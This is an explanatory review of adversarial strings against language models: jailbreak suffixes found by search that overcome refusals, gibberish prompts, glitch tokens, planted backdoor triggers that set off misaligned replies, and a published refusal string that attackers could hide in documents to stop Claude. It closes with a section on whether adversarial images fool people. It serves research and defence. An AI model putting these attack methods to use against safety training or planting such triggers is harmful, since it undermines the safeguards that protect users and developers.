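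The user's request already supplies the topic, so a string that overcomes a refusal might supply a style instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, used only harmless examples to search for suffixes that would make a model answer in a fixed format. On Llama 2 7B, their suffix for numbered lists produced that format about 87% of the time, and also led to harmful answers on 68% of harmful requests. A suffix for verse set the style equally well on the same model, but never overcame a refusal. A string can therefore set a style without weakening refusals, so the list suffix's effect on refusals must depend on the particular style or on something else about the string.

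They also tested suffixes found by a search on harmful requests and replies. Some of these also imposed a style on the model's replies, even though the search didn't target one. One suffix made the model present tips for staying healthy as a BASIC program, and it had a similar effect on more than half of the harmless requests they tried. At least some strings that overcome refusals therefore contain something like an instruction, although this doesn't establish that the instruction overcomes the refusal. Comparing the strings with a plain request for a BASIC program would help show whether it does.

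### Gibberish and irrelevant instructions

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, compared gibberish with readable text unrelated to the task. They had a language model write instructions about personas, rituals and tones of voice, discarded any that mentioned the subject of the questions, and kept those that most changed another model's answers. They then repeated the procedure with prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and consonant clusters.

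The table shows how often readable and gibberish prompts worked on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers. Each prompt was meant to make the model answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or choose option A regardless of the question. Each cell gives the figure for readable prompts first, then the figure for gibberish.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Option A |
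|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32% / 29% | 81% / 82% | 68% / 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% / 29% | 79% / 83% | 64% / 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33% / 36% | 79% / 76% | 70% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54% / 55% | 72% / 63% | nearly 100% / 57% |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that gibberish is enough to produce broad effects, but that a specific effect, such as always choosing option A, requires coherent language. The evidence for the claim about gibberish is weaker than it seems. Random guessing gives a wrong answer 75% of the time, and most of the reported wrong-answer rates are close to that, so a model could reach them by ignoring the question. On the two smallest models, gibberish and coherent prompts both gave fewer right answers than the best standard prompt. The published scores differ in steps of about 1.1 percentage points, which implies a test of about 90 questions, so a gap of three points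 is about three questions.

The result is clearer for the largest model. Its best score with a standard prompt was 41%, and both the readable prompts and the gibberish raised that to about 55%. But the gibberish still contained a few plain English instructions on how to present the answer, which could account for some or all of the gain.

The figures for option A can't support the second half of the conclusion either. With gibberish, the models still chose option A between 38% and 63% of the time, so the preference was weaker but not clearly absent. The readable prompts for this aim weren't really irrelevant, because the researchers had told the program that wrote them to use themes of being first. Those themes hint at the first option, so it makes sense that removing the meaning removed much of the effect.

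Forcing a model to produce a specific output doesn't generally require coherent language. Geiping and colleagues made Llama 2 produce chosen outputs with gibberish, but they used gradients to find the strings. The language model that wrote Batorski and colleagues' prompts had no gradients to guide its search.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that adding a remark about cats to a maths problem makes a model more likely to get it wrong. The remark makes sense to people, and the model can presumably answer questions about it, but it is irrelevant to the problem. It may be a distraction, in which case a sentence about the weather should cause as many errors. Or the model may treat it as a clue, because maths problems don't usually include irrelevant details. Testing many sentences of the same length on different subjects would show whether it matters that the remark is about cats.

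A message in a cipher looks like gibberish, but a person with the key can read it, and a model that decodes it responds to its content. If the message asks for a list of capital cities and the model provides one, the content completely explains the effect. Being unreadable at first sight is therefore a weak reason to call the message meaningless.

The string that made an imaginary car dealer's chatbot promise a refund is harder to classify, because it contained broken pieces of "yes" and "refund". If replacing the pieces of "refund" with pieces of "discount" made the chatbot promise a discount, those pieces would be determining what it promised, much as "Toronto" led to "Canada". But they still might not be what made the chatbot disobey its orders. One could test that by deleting them and seeing whether it still broke some other rule.

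The table applies the same questions to all these cases. An entry of "unclear" means that no experiment described here settles the matter.

| Input | Can people read it? | Does the model use its content? | Does the content explain the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about cats | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Message in a cipher | With the key | Yes, if the model decodes it | Yes |
| Duan and colleagues' rewritten texts | In fragments | Yes | Yes |
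| Evil twins | In fragments | Yes, at least for some tokens | Partly |
| Racist trigger for GPT-2 | In fragments | Yes | Largely |
| Refund string | In fragments | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zhao and colleagues' suffix for numbered lists | Unclear | Yes, as a style | Unclear for refusals |
| Typical GCG string against refusals | Hardly | Sometimes | Unclear |

### Which strings deserve the word

Transfer between models provides further evidence about the last row. If non-robust features explain why adversarial images transfer, then strings that carry content should transfer better than strings that exploit the quirks of one model. Evil twins and rewritten texts did work on quite different models, including commercial ones. Strings built to stop refusals mostly didn't, except on models that were easy to break anyway. This suggests that the content of these strings, if they have any, isn't the main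 reason they work. But the comparison is unfair, because developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests in many forms, not to refuse garbled requests about stars. A string could convey the same style to two models but overcome the refusal in only one.

The models' internal activity doesn't settle whether the strings are meaningless to them either. A meaningless string could draw attention away from the request and weaken the signal along the refusal direction. So could a string that means "answer as a BASIC program" to the model, since an instruction that strongly affects the reply presumably has to draw attention too.

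Most of the strings that these searches produce are non-semantic in the first of the three senses, if the word allows for a few readable fragments, because no ordinary reader could explain their effects by reading them. In the second sense, the word is wrong for many of them, and nobody has shown that it is right for any particular string that stops refusals. To show that, researchers would have to rule out every topic, style and instruction that the string might carry, and experiments can only rule these out one at a time.

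The third sense is the most plausible one for strings that stop refusals. Some of these strings carry content, but no one has yet identified content that would explain why the refusal fails. Cherepanova and Zou's suggestion that safety training doesn't extend to such unusual inputs would fit this well, because an input can be unusual whether or not it means anything. A single experiment could count strongly against the third sense for a given string. Researchers would work out what the string conveys and write it in plain English. If the English version overcame refusals just as often, they would have good reason to stop calling the string non-semantic in any sense but the first.

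## Glitch tokens, planted triggers and built-in test strings

Some odd strings that affect chatbots were not found by optimisation. In early 2023, ChatGPT couldn't repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers have trained models that switch from English to French after three particular Latin words. A line of text from Anthropic's documentation used to stop conversations in which Claude read it. These strings have different causes from the ones that search programs find, and the cause affects who can exploit a string and how a developer can get rid of it.

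### The word that ChatGPT couldn't repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins found "SolidGoldMagikarp" by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They had grouped the 50,257 tokens of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models by the similarity of their embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest the middle of each group, the same few kept turning up, whatever the group was about. These included "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and long runs of joined-up computer terms. Many of them lay close to the average of all the embeddings.

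When the pair asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". Depending on the token, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out an unrelated word or insulted the user.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. They gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had trouble with, in lists of 50, and ChatGPT failed to repeat 374. Most were pieces of familiar words, which it completed, returning "website" for "bsite". The pair called about 133 of them "truly weird". On 14 February 2023 they added that ChatGPT no longer seemed to have the problem, though other OpenAI models still did.

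### How a token can miss its training

Developers set a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often using a separate, smaller collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears thousands of times in a web forum can become a single token this way.

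The developers may then leave that forum out of the model's training text. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected this had happened, because many of their tokens looked like scraps of text from online shops, Reddit threads and gaming logs. If a token never occurs in training, the model never learns what to do with it.

Glitch tokens can also come from leftover word fragments. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a forum post, points out that GPT-2's vocabulary contains "practition" as well as "practitioner" and "practitioners". When one of the longer words occurs in a text, the tokenizer uses the token for the whole word, so "practition" hardly ever appears by itself. It stays in the vocabulary because byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones.

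A single document can be enough to create a token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing computer code, to one file that repeated the same passage of mock Latin. They traced others to a list of solutions to a Swiss German word game.

Land and Bartolo's method for finding such tokens uses a side effect of training. Many developers shrink a model's parameters by a tiny fraction at every step, a practice called weight decay. Training also keeps adjusting the embeddings of tokens that occur in the text, but in many models the input embedding of an absent token only shrinks. If $c$ is the fraction removed at each step, the length of the embedding after $N$ steps is

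$$\|e_N\| = (1 - c)^N \, \|e_0\|$$

If $c$ were 0.00001, for example, less than 1% of the original length would remain after 500,000 steps. The researchers therefore ranked tokens by the length of their embeddings. Length is a poor guide in models that use the same embeddings for input and output, so for those they measured how closely each embedding's direction matched those of tokens known to be unused.

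The researchers then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that would make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. To check how many such tokens they missed by testing only 2%, they also tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data. This confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

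| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |

The top three rows are good evidence that the problem comes from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used for training. GPT-J's makers reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on different text, and GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which isn't among GPT-2's. GPT-NeoX's makers used the same collection for both the vocabulary and training, and only ten tokens failed. Across the models they tested, Land and Bartolo put the typical share at 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

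### Glitch tokens in newer models

Land and Bartolo didn't have the weights of commercial models, so they tested those models by asking them to repeat suspicious strings. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own glitch tokens, several of which apparently came from Chinese advertisements. Some tokens caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none of these did in the Claude 3 models.

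The newest figures are much higher, but they use a far broader definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models, and classed between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. A token qualified if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Language models often miscount letters even in common words. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test, so at least 8% of each vocabulary would still qualify without it. But one wrong answer is a much weaker sign than a probability that stays below 1% on several prompts, so the two sets of figures don't show that the problem has grown.

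Tang and colleagues also cite user reports that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the report about Claude describes something else. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Claude wrote strange text in reply to a short phrase that refers to something "below", followed by a dash and nothing more. The post suggests that Claude was continuing what looked like an unfinished message. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things describes sending the same model bare punctuation 649 times in July 2026. One reply was about 5,000 tokens long and was about a cartographer. Punctuation marks are among the most common tokens in any training text, so too little training on them can hardly be the cause.

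### Whether glitch tokens give control

Anyone who knows a glitch token can type it, and people also type some by accident because they are product names or pieces of computer code. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model received the name of a web icon collection as a single token and described a game about building forts. When a space in the middle of the name split it into ordinary tokens, the model described the icons.

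The effects can be consistent. When tested with one of Rumbelow and Watkins' tokens, the GPT-3 model replied "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the request, although they had not chosen that reply. Only one other token was as consistent. Some tokens produced different replies to the same prompt, even at a setting that should always select the most probable next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

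A newer detection method relies on this uncertainty. Wu (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, uses a gradient-guided search to look for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in the vocabulary. The entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A search for a trigger string usually has the opposite aim, which is to concentrate the probability on a chosen output.

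Glitch tokens can nevertheless weaken the refusals that models learn in safety training. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests, but only to 6.1% after the researchers replaced the glitch tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. The difference must therefore come from how the software divided the text into tokens. This effect still doesn't let an attacker choose what the model writes.

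A search program can also include glitch tokens in the strings it builds. Land and Bartolo noticed that several of Llama 2's poorly trained tokens had appeared in the work of Geiping and colleagues, who used searches to steer that model's output. In such a case, the search finds a way to control the model using a token that became unusual by accident.

### Removing them

The best time to remove glitch tokens is before training. Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data, then looking for poorly trained tokens after a small trial run.

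Repairing a finished model is harder. One method is to delete the rule that creates a glitch token, so that the software splits the text into smaller pieces. When Tang and colleagues tried this on a Llama and a Qwen model, it fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, because longer words depend on the same rules. "Infrastructure", for example, was split into three tokens because the software had been building it from a glitch token. Since normal tokens are far more numerous, both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

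The researchers therefore left the rules alone and replaced only the glitch tokens in the finished sequence, using whichever split had worked best in tests. This fixed 85% of them on average. It can't fix a token that can't be spelled with other tokens, and a developer must repeat the tests whenever the model changes. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) instead add a small trained component to the model and report repairing 86.9% of glitch tokens, but the same method repaired 70.7% in Tang and colleagues' tests.

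### Triggers planted by training

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and its effect. In the simplest case, they add some examples to the training data in which a trigger $t$ comes with the output they want, $y^*$. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{ordinary}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \sum_{\text{planted}} \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first sum keeps the model's behaviour normal without the trigger, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. The second teaches it the planted response.

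Planting a trigger minimises almost the same loss as searching for one, but it changes the model's parameters instead of the string. The attacker can therefore choose almost any string, including an ordinary word, but needs some influence over training, perhaps by contributing to a public dataset or by publishing a model for others to build on. Once the trigger is planted, anyone who knows it can use it without having the weights.

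IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this threat from 2019, called TrojAI. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. In large models the traces are too faint.
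- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to find an input that sets off the unwanted behaviour. It needs far more computing time but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

Detecting a backdoor doesn't remove it. Reese and colleagues say that removing one completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, because some weakness may remain after a repair. They also consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The programme ended before the latest generation of models, but larger models make these difficulties worse.

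The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Trigger inversion can therefore find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. The gibberish strings from earlier sections are arguably natural trojans.

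### What a planted trigger does inside a model

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of open models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's makers planted two triggers during the main stage of training, each consisting of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, the other in German.

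The researchers tested whether the triggers act through separate mechanisms or through the parts of the model that normally determine its language. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger as long as the real one. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output after the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more probable, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same procedure without a trigger to find the heads that encode whether the preceding text is in French or English.

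They compared the ten most important heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. For two lists of ten heads, 0.18 means they share three (3 of 17 distinct heads), and 0.43 means they share six (6 of 14). Chance alone would give less than 0.01. The trigger also left a recognisable trace within the first quarter of the model's layers, well before the language heads that responded most strongly in the 8-billion-parameter model.

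This is good evidence that planted triggers use the model's ordinary language machinery. The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is mixed. Disabling them made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without a trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think French may be a default for models trained on so much of it.

If the result holds more widely, a detector that looks for abnormal activity inside a model could miss a backdoor, because the activity is the same as when the model writes French for an ordinary reason. Disabling the heads would also harm the model's normal abilities. But the model could already switch languages well, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way.

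### Triggers that survive rewording

Planted triggers are traditionally brittle, and changing one character can disable them. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, reports some that are not brittle. The experiments build on emergent misalignment, an earlier discovery that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, may also behave badly on unrelated subjects.

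Saxena trained three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. Every request in the training data ended with an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered eight general questions, such as what they would do as world leader. With the instruction, between 12.2% and 22.8% of the replies were misaligned. Without it, the rate was at most 1.0%, so ordinary testing would have revealed almost nothing. But models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned replies 6% to 16% of the time even without the instruction.

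Rewording the instruction weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In one model, the original wording gave a rate of 21.8%, and two paraphrases gave 11.2% and 10.0%. Saxena also trained a model with an instruction to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with that phrase, 23.8% with a version about quacking, and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck".

Saxena concludes that the models respond to the trigger's meaning and not to its exact form. The claim about form is well supported, but the claim about meaning is less certain, because both paraphrases still contained the two tags and every version of the other phrase contained the word "duck". A model that had learned to react to the tags and that word would produce the same results. Further tests could use a phrase about a mallard, which keeps much of the meaning without the word, and one about a horse, which keeps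 the form of the instruction but changes the animal.

The higher rate for the quacking duck may also be chance. The paper describes 400 replies per phrase, but all the rates in the duck experiment are multiples of 1.25 percentage points, allowing for rounding, which would fit 80 replies per phrase. If there were only 80, the difference is between 19 bad replies and 14.

Even a trigger that depends on meaning can be non-semantic in the sense that its meaning doesn't explain the behavior it sets off. Anyone can understand an instruction to mention a duck, but only the model's training explains why that instruction would lead to malicious answers. Such a trigger would get past a filter that blocks improbable text or one that blocks an exact phrase.

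### A string that Anthropic built in

Anthropic's service can cut off a reply partway through, and developers who build products on Claude need to check that their software handles this. Anthropic therefore published a test string that would cause a refusal on demand, so that developers could run the check without writing a forbidden request.

Aphyr, a blogger tired of machine-written spam, put the string on every page of his site. When he asked Claude about a page, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged the chat. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, a computer security page, Frichette explains that an attacker could hide the string in a document, a support ticket or a shared chat, and Claude would stop when it reached the text. If the software kept the string in the conversation's history, every later message would also fail until someone cleared the history.

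The evidence suggests that the reaction came from a filter around the model. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes itself from those by "streaming classifiers", which check the conversation as the reply appears. The classifiers end the reply with a special status code, while the model's own refusals arrive as normal text. The test string produced the status code, and Aphyr's notice also mentioned filters. The documentation doesn't explain how the service recognised the string, but a simple text comparison would have been enough.

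Aphyr found that the string worked only when he marked it as computer code, not in an ordinary paragraph. This may be because the software that converts web pages for Claude alters some punctuation in ordinary text but leaves code unchanged, so an exact comparison would fail for the paragraph. If so, the failure had nothing to do with how a language model reads.

The effect was part of the service, so Anthropic could remove it without retraining a model. Frichette reports that the string no longer worked by May 2026, and Anthropic's page no longer includes it. A second published string, meant for testing how software handles hidden reasoning, never worked reliably in his tests.

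### Comparing the four kinds

Someone who finds a strange string may not know which kind it is. A refusal with a special status code suggests a filter, and a single token that the model can't repeat is probably a glitch token. Planted triggers are harder to tell from triggers that a search found in an untouched model, because both are short inputs with a strong effect. The training data would show whether a trigger was planted, but few outsiders can see that data.

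| Kind of string | Origin | Reliability | Transfer | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | Optimised against a finished model | From almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the aim; often fragile | Uneven, and weak on many safety-trained models | From preventing a refusal to producing a short text chosen in advance |
| Glitch token | A mismatch between the text behind the vocabulary and the training text | High for failure to repeat the token; the reply itself is often unpredictable | Only to models with the same vocabulary, and not to all of those | Low: disruption, and sometimes a weaker refusal |
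| Planted trigger | Examples added in training | Depends on the training: high for Gaperon's Latin words, 12–23% for Saxena's medical models | To copies of the model, or to models trained on the same examples | Potentially high, since whoever plants it chooses the effect |
| Anthropic's test string | Designed into the service | High when it arrived unaltered, until Anthropic disabled it | Across Claude models from Claude 4 onwards, but not to other companies' services | One fixed effect: the reply stops |

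## Whether adversarial images affect people

Researchers can't input a trigger string into a person as they can into a language model, so they have mostly used pictures to look for a similar weakness in people. They can give a person and a neural network the same photograph and the same choice of labels, then count how often altering the photograph changes the answer. Researchers disagree, though, about what would show that an altered picture had fooled somebody.

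### Two definitions

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define adversarial examples fairly loosely. A small change to a picture has to cause a mistake, but people may notice the change. They point out that no adversarial example for people could exist if the change had to be imperceptible, because someone who sees a dog where there used to be a cat has perceived a difference. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people give the unaltered picture, and a change as small if people with unlimited time would still give the altered picture that label.

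Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, set a much higher bar, which they take from the weakness that networks have. Let $i$ be any picture that the observer labels correctly, and $t$ any other class, chosen in advance. There has to be a small change $\delta$ for which the observer's answer $f$ satisfies

$$f(i + \delta) = t, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

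Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, or 1% of the range, an attacker can make a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile in the same photograph. They call this the crocodile conjecture.

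They admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether it is true, and they describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. People would look straight at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They don't specify what share of the answers would have to be "crocodile", but presumably most would, since the claim is about what people see. They expect "banana" mainly because people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny change to each pixel can't change an object's outline much. In one of their earlier experiments, people who saw the shape of a cat filled in with elephant skin nearly always called it a cat, while networks often classified it by the skin.

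Wichmann and Geirhos also exclude pictures that are simply hard to recognise, ambiguous figures such as the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and visual illusions. Each of these depends on a particular picture or arrangement of shapes, whereas an attacker can alter almost any photograph to fool a network.

One of Elsayed and colleagues' pictures shows a spider, altered by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. People who saw it for about a fifteenth of a second often mistook it for a snake. The picture meets the first definition because people made this mistake even though the alteration was small enough that, with time to look, they would generally still recognise the original object. It fails the second because the change was more than twelve times larger than the crocodile test allows and people saw the picture too briefly. A spider and a snake are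 also easier to confuse than a banana and a crocodile.

The stricter definition is closer to what makes trigger strings alarming, because it requires an outcome that someone else chose. The looser one is better for testing whether people are sensitive to these alterations at all.

### Brief glimpses

Experimenters can't compute gradients for a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer. They searched for alterations that fooled ten networks at once, much as Zou and colleagues built trigger strings using several chatbots, and then tested whether the same alterations worked on people. They made the networks more like human sight by adding a layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does.

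The 38 participants sorted pictures into two categories, such as cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns.

A strong alteration could cause errors just by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also added each one upside down as a control. This kept its strength but stopped it from lining up with the picture. On two networks that they had not used in the search, the upright alterations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels.

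People also made more mistakes with the upright alterations than with the upside-down ones. This was true in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of categories they worked on. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group, and reports an average rise in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

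Even this comparison doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the alterations simply make the pictures harder to recognize. An upright alteration might cover the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while an upside-down one covers less important parts. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave another group unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright alterations and 8.9% with the control pictures. The researchers accept that covered features may explain part of the original effect.

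Another test by Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem because it had no correct answer. For example, they might alter a photograph of an aeroplane to look like a dog to the networks, then make people choose between "cat" and "dog". Covering part of an aeroplane shouldn't favour either answer. But for all three pairs of categories, people chose the answer the alteration was aimed at more than half the time. This bias was clear in their faster answers but not statistically reliable in their slowest ones.

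Wichmann and Geirhos think these choices are sensible for studying small effects, but they object to the claim that the experiment found adversarial examples for people. Even with unaltered pictures, participants chose correctly only about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. The pictures also extended well outside the centre of vision, and the categories in each pair were related. The experiment therefore shows that altering a picture can sway people who are already uncertain, but it provides little evidence about pictures that people recognise easily.

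Most of the pictures didn't fool people who had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to correct its first impression, through connections that the networks lack. But unhurried viewers might still be vulnerable to alterations that a search on these networks doesn't find. Llama 2 similarly looked safe when researchers tested it only with strings built on other models.

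### Unhurried choices between two pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. In their most informative experiment, they showed people two copies of the same photograph side by side. They had altered one copy to make networks label it a cat, for example, and the other to make networks label it a truck. They then asked which copy looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette.

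The design addresses the worry that people were only reacting to spoiled pictures. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted copy would give the same answer whether the question was about cats or trucks, but the 389 participants' answers changed with the question. Averaged over all the sizes of alteration, they picked the copy that matched the question about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

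People's tendency to pick the matching copy grew with the size of the alteration, but it persisted even at the smallest size, a change of at most 2 brightness steps out of 255. At that size, people picked the matching copy 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to build the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time.

Two more experiments, each with about 390 people, gave similar results. In one, both copies showed a real cat, with one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one, and the lean was 3 to 5 percentage points. In the other, the researchers compared an alteration with its mirror image, and the lean was 5 to 7 points.

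A change of 2 steps is about 0.8% of the range, just within the limit of the crocodile test. A change within that limit can therefore influence people, though only when they compare two almost identical pictures. People made relatively few errors when naming what a single picture showed, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

The researchers also compared alterations from two kinds of network that were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. One kind used self-attention, as language models do, and the other used a more traditional design that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. When people saw an altered copy from each side by side, they judged the one from the self-attention network to be more like the target about 60% of the time. That network's alterations tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's preferences were weakly related to how strong those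 edges were. This fits Wichmann and Geirhos' point about shape, since a change along an outline is more likely to matter to a person than a faint texture.

### Why a lean towards "cat" isn't seeing a cat

In a forced-choice test, people must pick one of the answers on offer, even if none seems right. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, by two of the researchers (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), reports that neither picture in such a pair looked anything like a cat and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The test is useful because it can pick up effects that people don't notice in themselves, but it also makes a very weak effect look like an opinion.

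One way to put 52% in proportion is to imagine that the alteration settles some share $q$ of the choices and that people toss a coin for the rest. The matching copy then wins with probability

$$p = q + \frac{1 - q}{2}$$

A $p$ of 52% gives a $q$ of 4%, so people chose as if the alteration had determined 4 of every 100 choices. The network's $p$ of 85.3% gives a $q$ of about 71%.

A slightly more realistic model shows why such a lean needn't lead anyone to see a cat. Suppose that each look at a picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence for "cat", which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If the average is higher by $\mu$ for one copy than for the other, and the viewer picks whichever seems more cat-like, the chance of picking the matching copy is

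$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A result of 52% requires a $\mu$ of only about 0.07. Now suppose that the same viewer sees one copy alone and calls it a cat only if the evidence is at least 3 above the usual level for an omelette. Without the alteration, that would happen about 14 times in 10,000. If the alteration adds 0.07, it would happen about 17 times in 10,000. The threshold of 3 is invented, but any high threshold leads to the same conclusion. An experimenter could detect the lean in side-by-side comparisons after a few thousand choices, and the viewer would still go on seeing omelettes.

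The result also depends on how the question is asked. A person who plainly sees bananas and can answer "banana" has no reason to rely on a faint impression of a crocodile. If neither answer is correct, or if both pictures show the same bananas, that impression may be the only basis for choosing. The crocodile test allows the correct answer, so an alteration is much less likely to affect people's choices there than in a comparison between two copies.

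Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, showed that the choice of test can change the apparent gap between people and machines just as much in the other direction. They used recordings of spoken English from which a program had removed sounds that a speech-recognition system didn't need. The system could still recognize the words, but in a 2016 study by Carlini and others, no listener could transcribe them, and the team reported that people didn't even take the recordings for speech.

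Lepori and Firestone replaced transcription with easier tests and recruited 100 people for each. Guessing would have given 50% in all of them.

| What listeners had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips was speech, when one was the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip was speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

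So people understood some of the speech that the transcription test had suggested they couldn't. The sums are the most demanding test, because a listener who misses one number can't work out the answer. Lepori and Firestone checked whether people had caught only "plus" or "minus" and guessed the larger or smaller number accordingly. Listeners did as well on the problems where this trick would give the wrong answer as on the others.

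But listeners would also score 64.6% if they understood about 29 problems in 100 and guessed the rest, which is far from the machine's performance. The recordings contained real words, and listeners picked up some of them, much as a patient reader can recover part of an arithmetic problem from Duan and colleagues' gibberish, so nobody was being fooled.

### Guessing what a network saw

A program can build an adversarial image from scratch, such as a pattern of stripes or coloured dots that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess the network's label. They showed 200 people 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a label taken from another pattern, and told them to think like a machine. People chose the network's label 74% of the time.

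Zhou and Firestone reported that when participants in a later experiment could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The figure was 90% for another group, who were asked to say what each picture was, with no mention of a machine. Agreement was above chance even for patterns that looked like television static, which other researchers had called totally unrecognisable.

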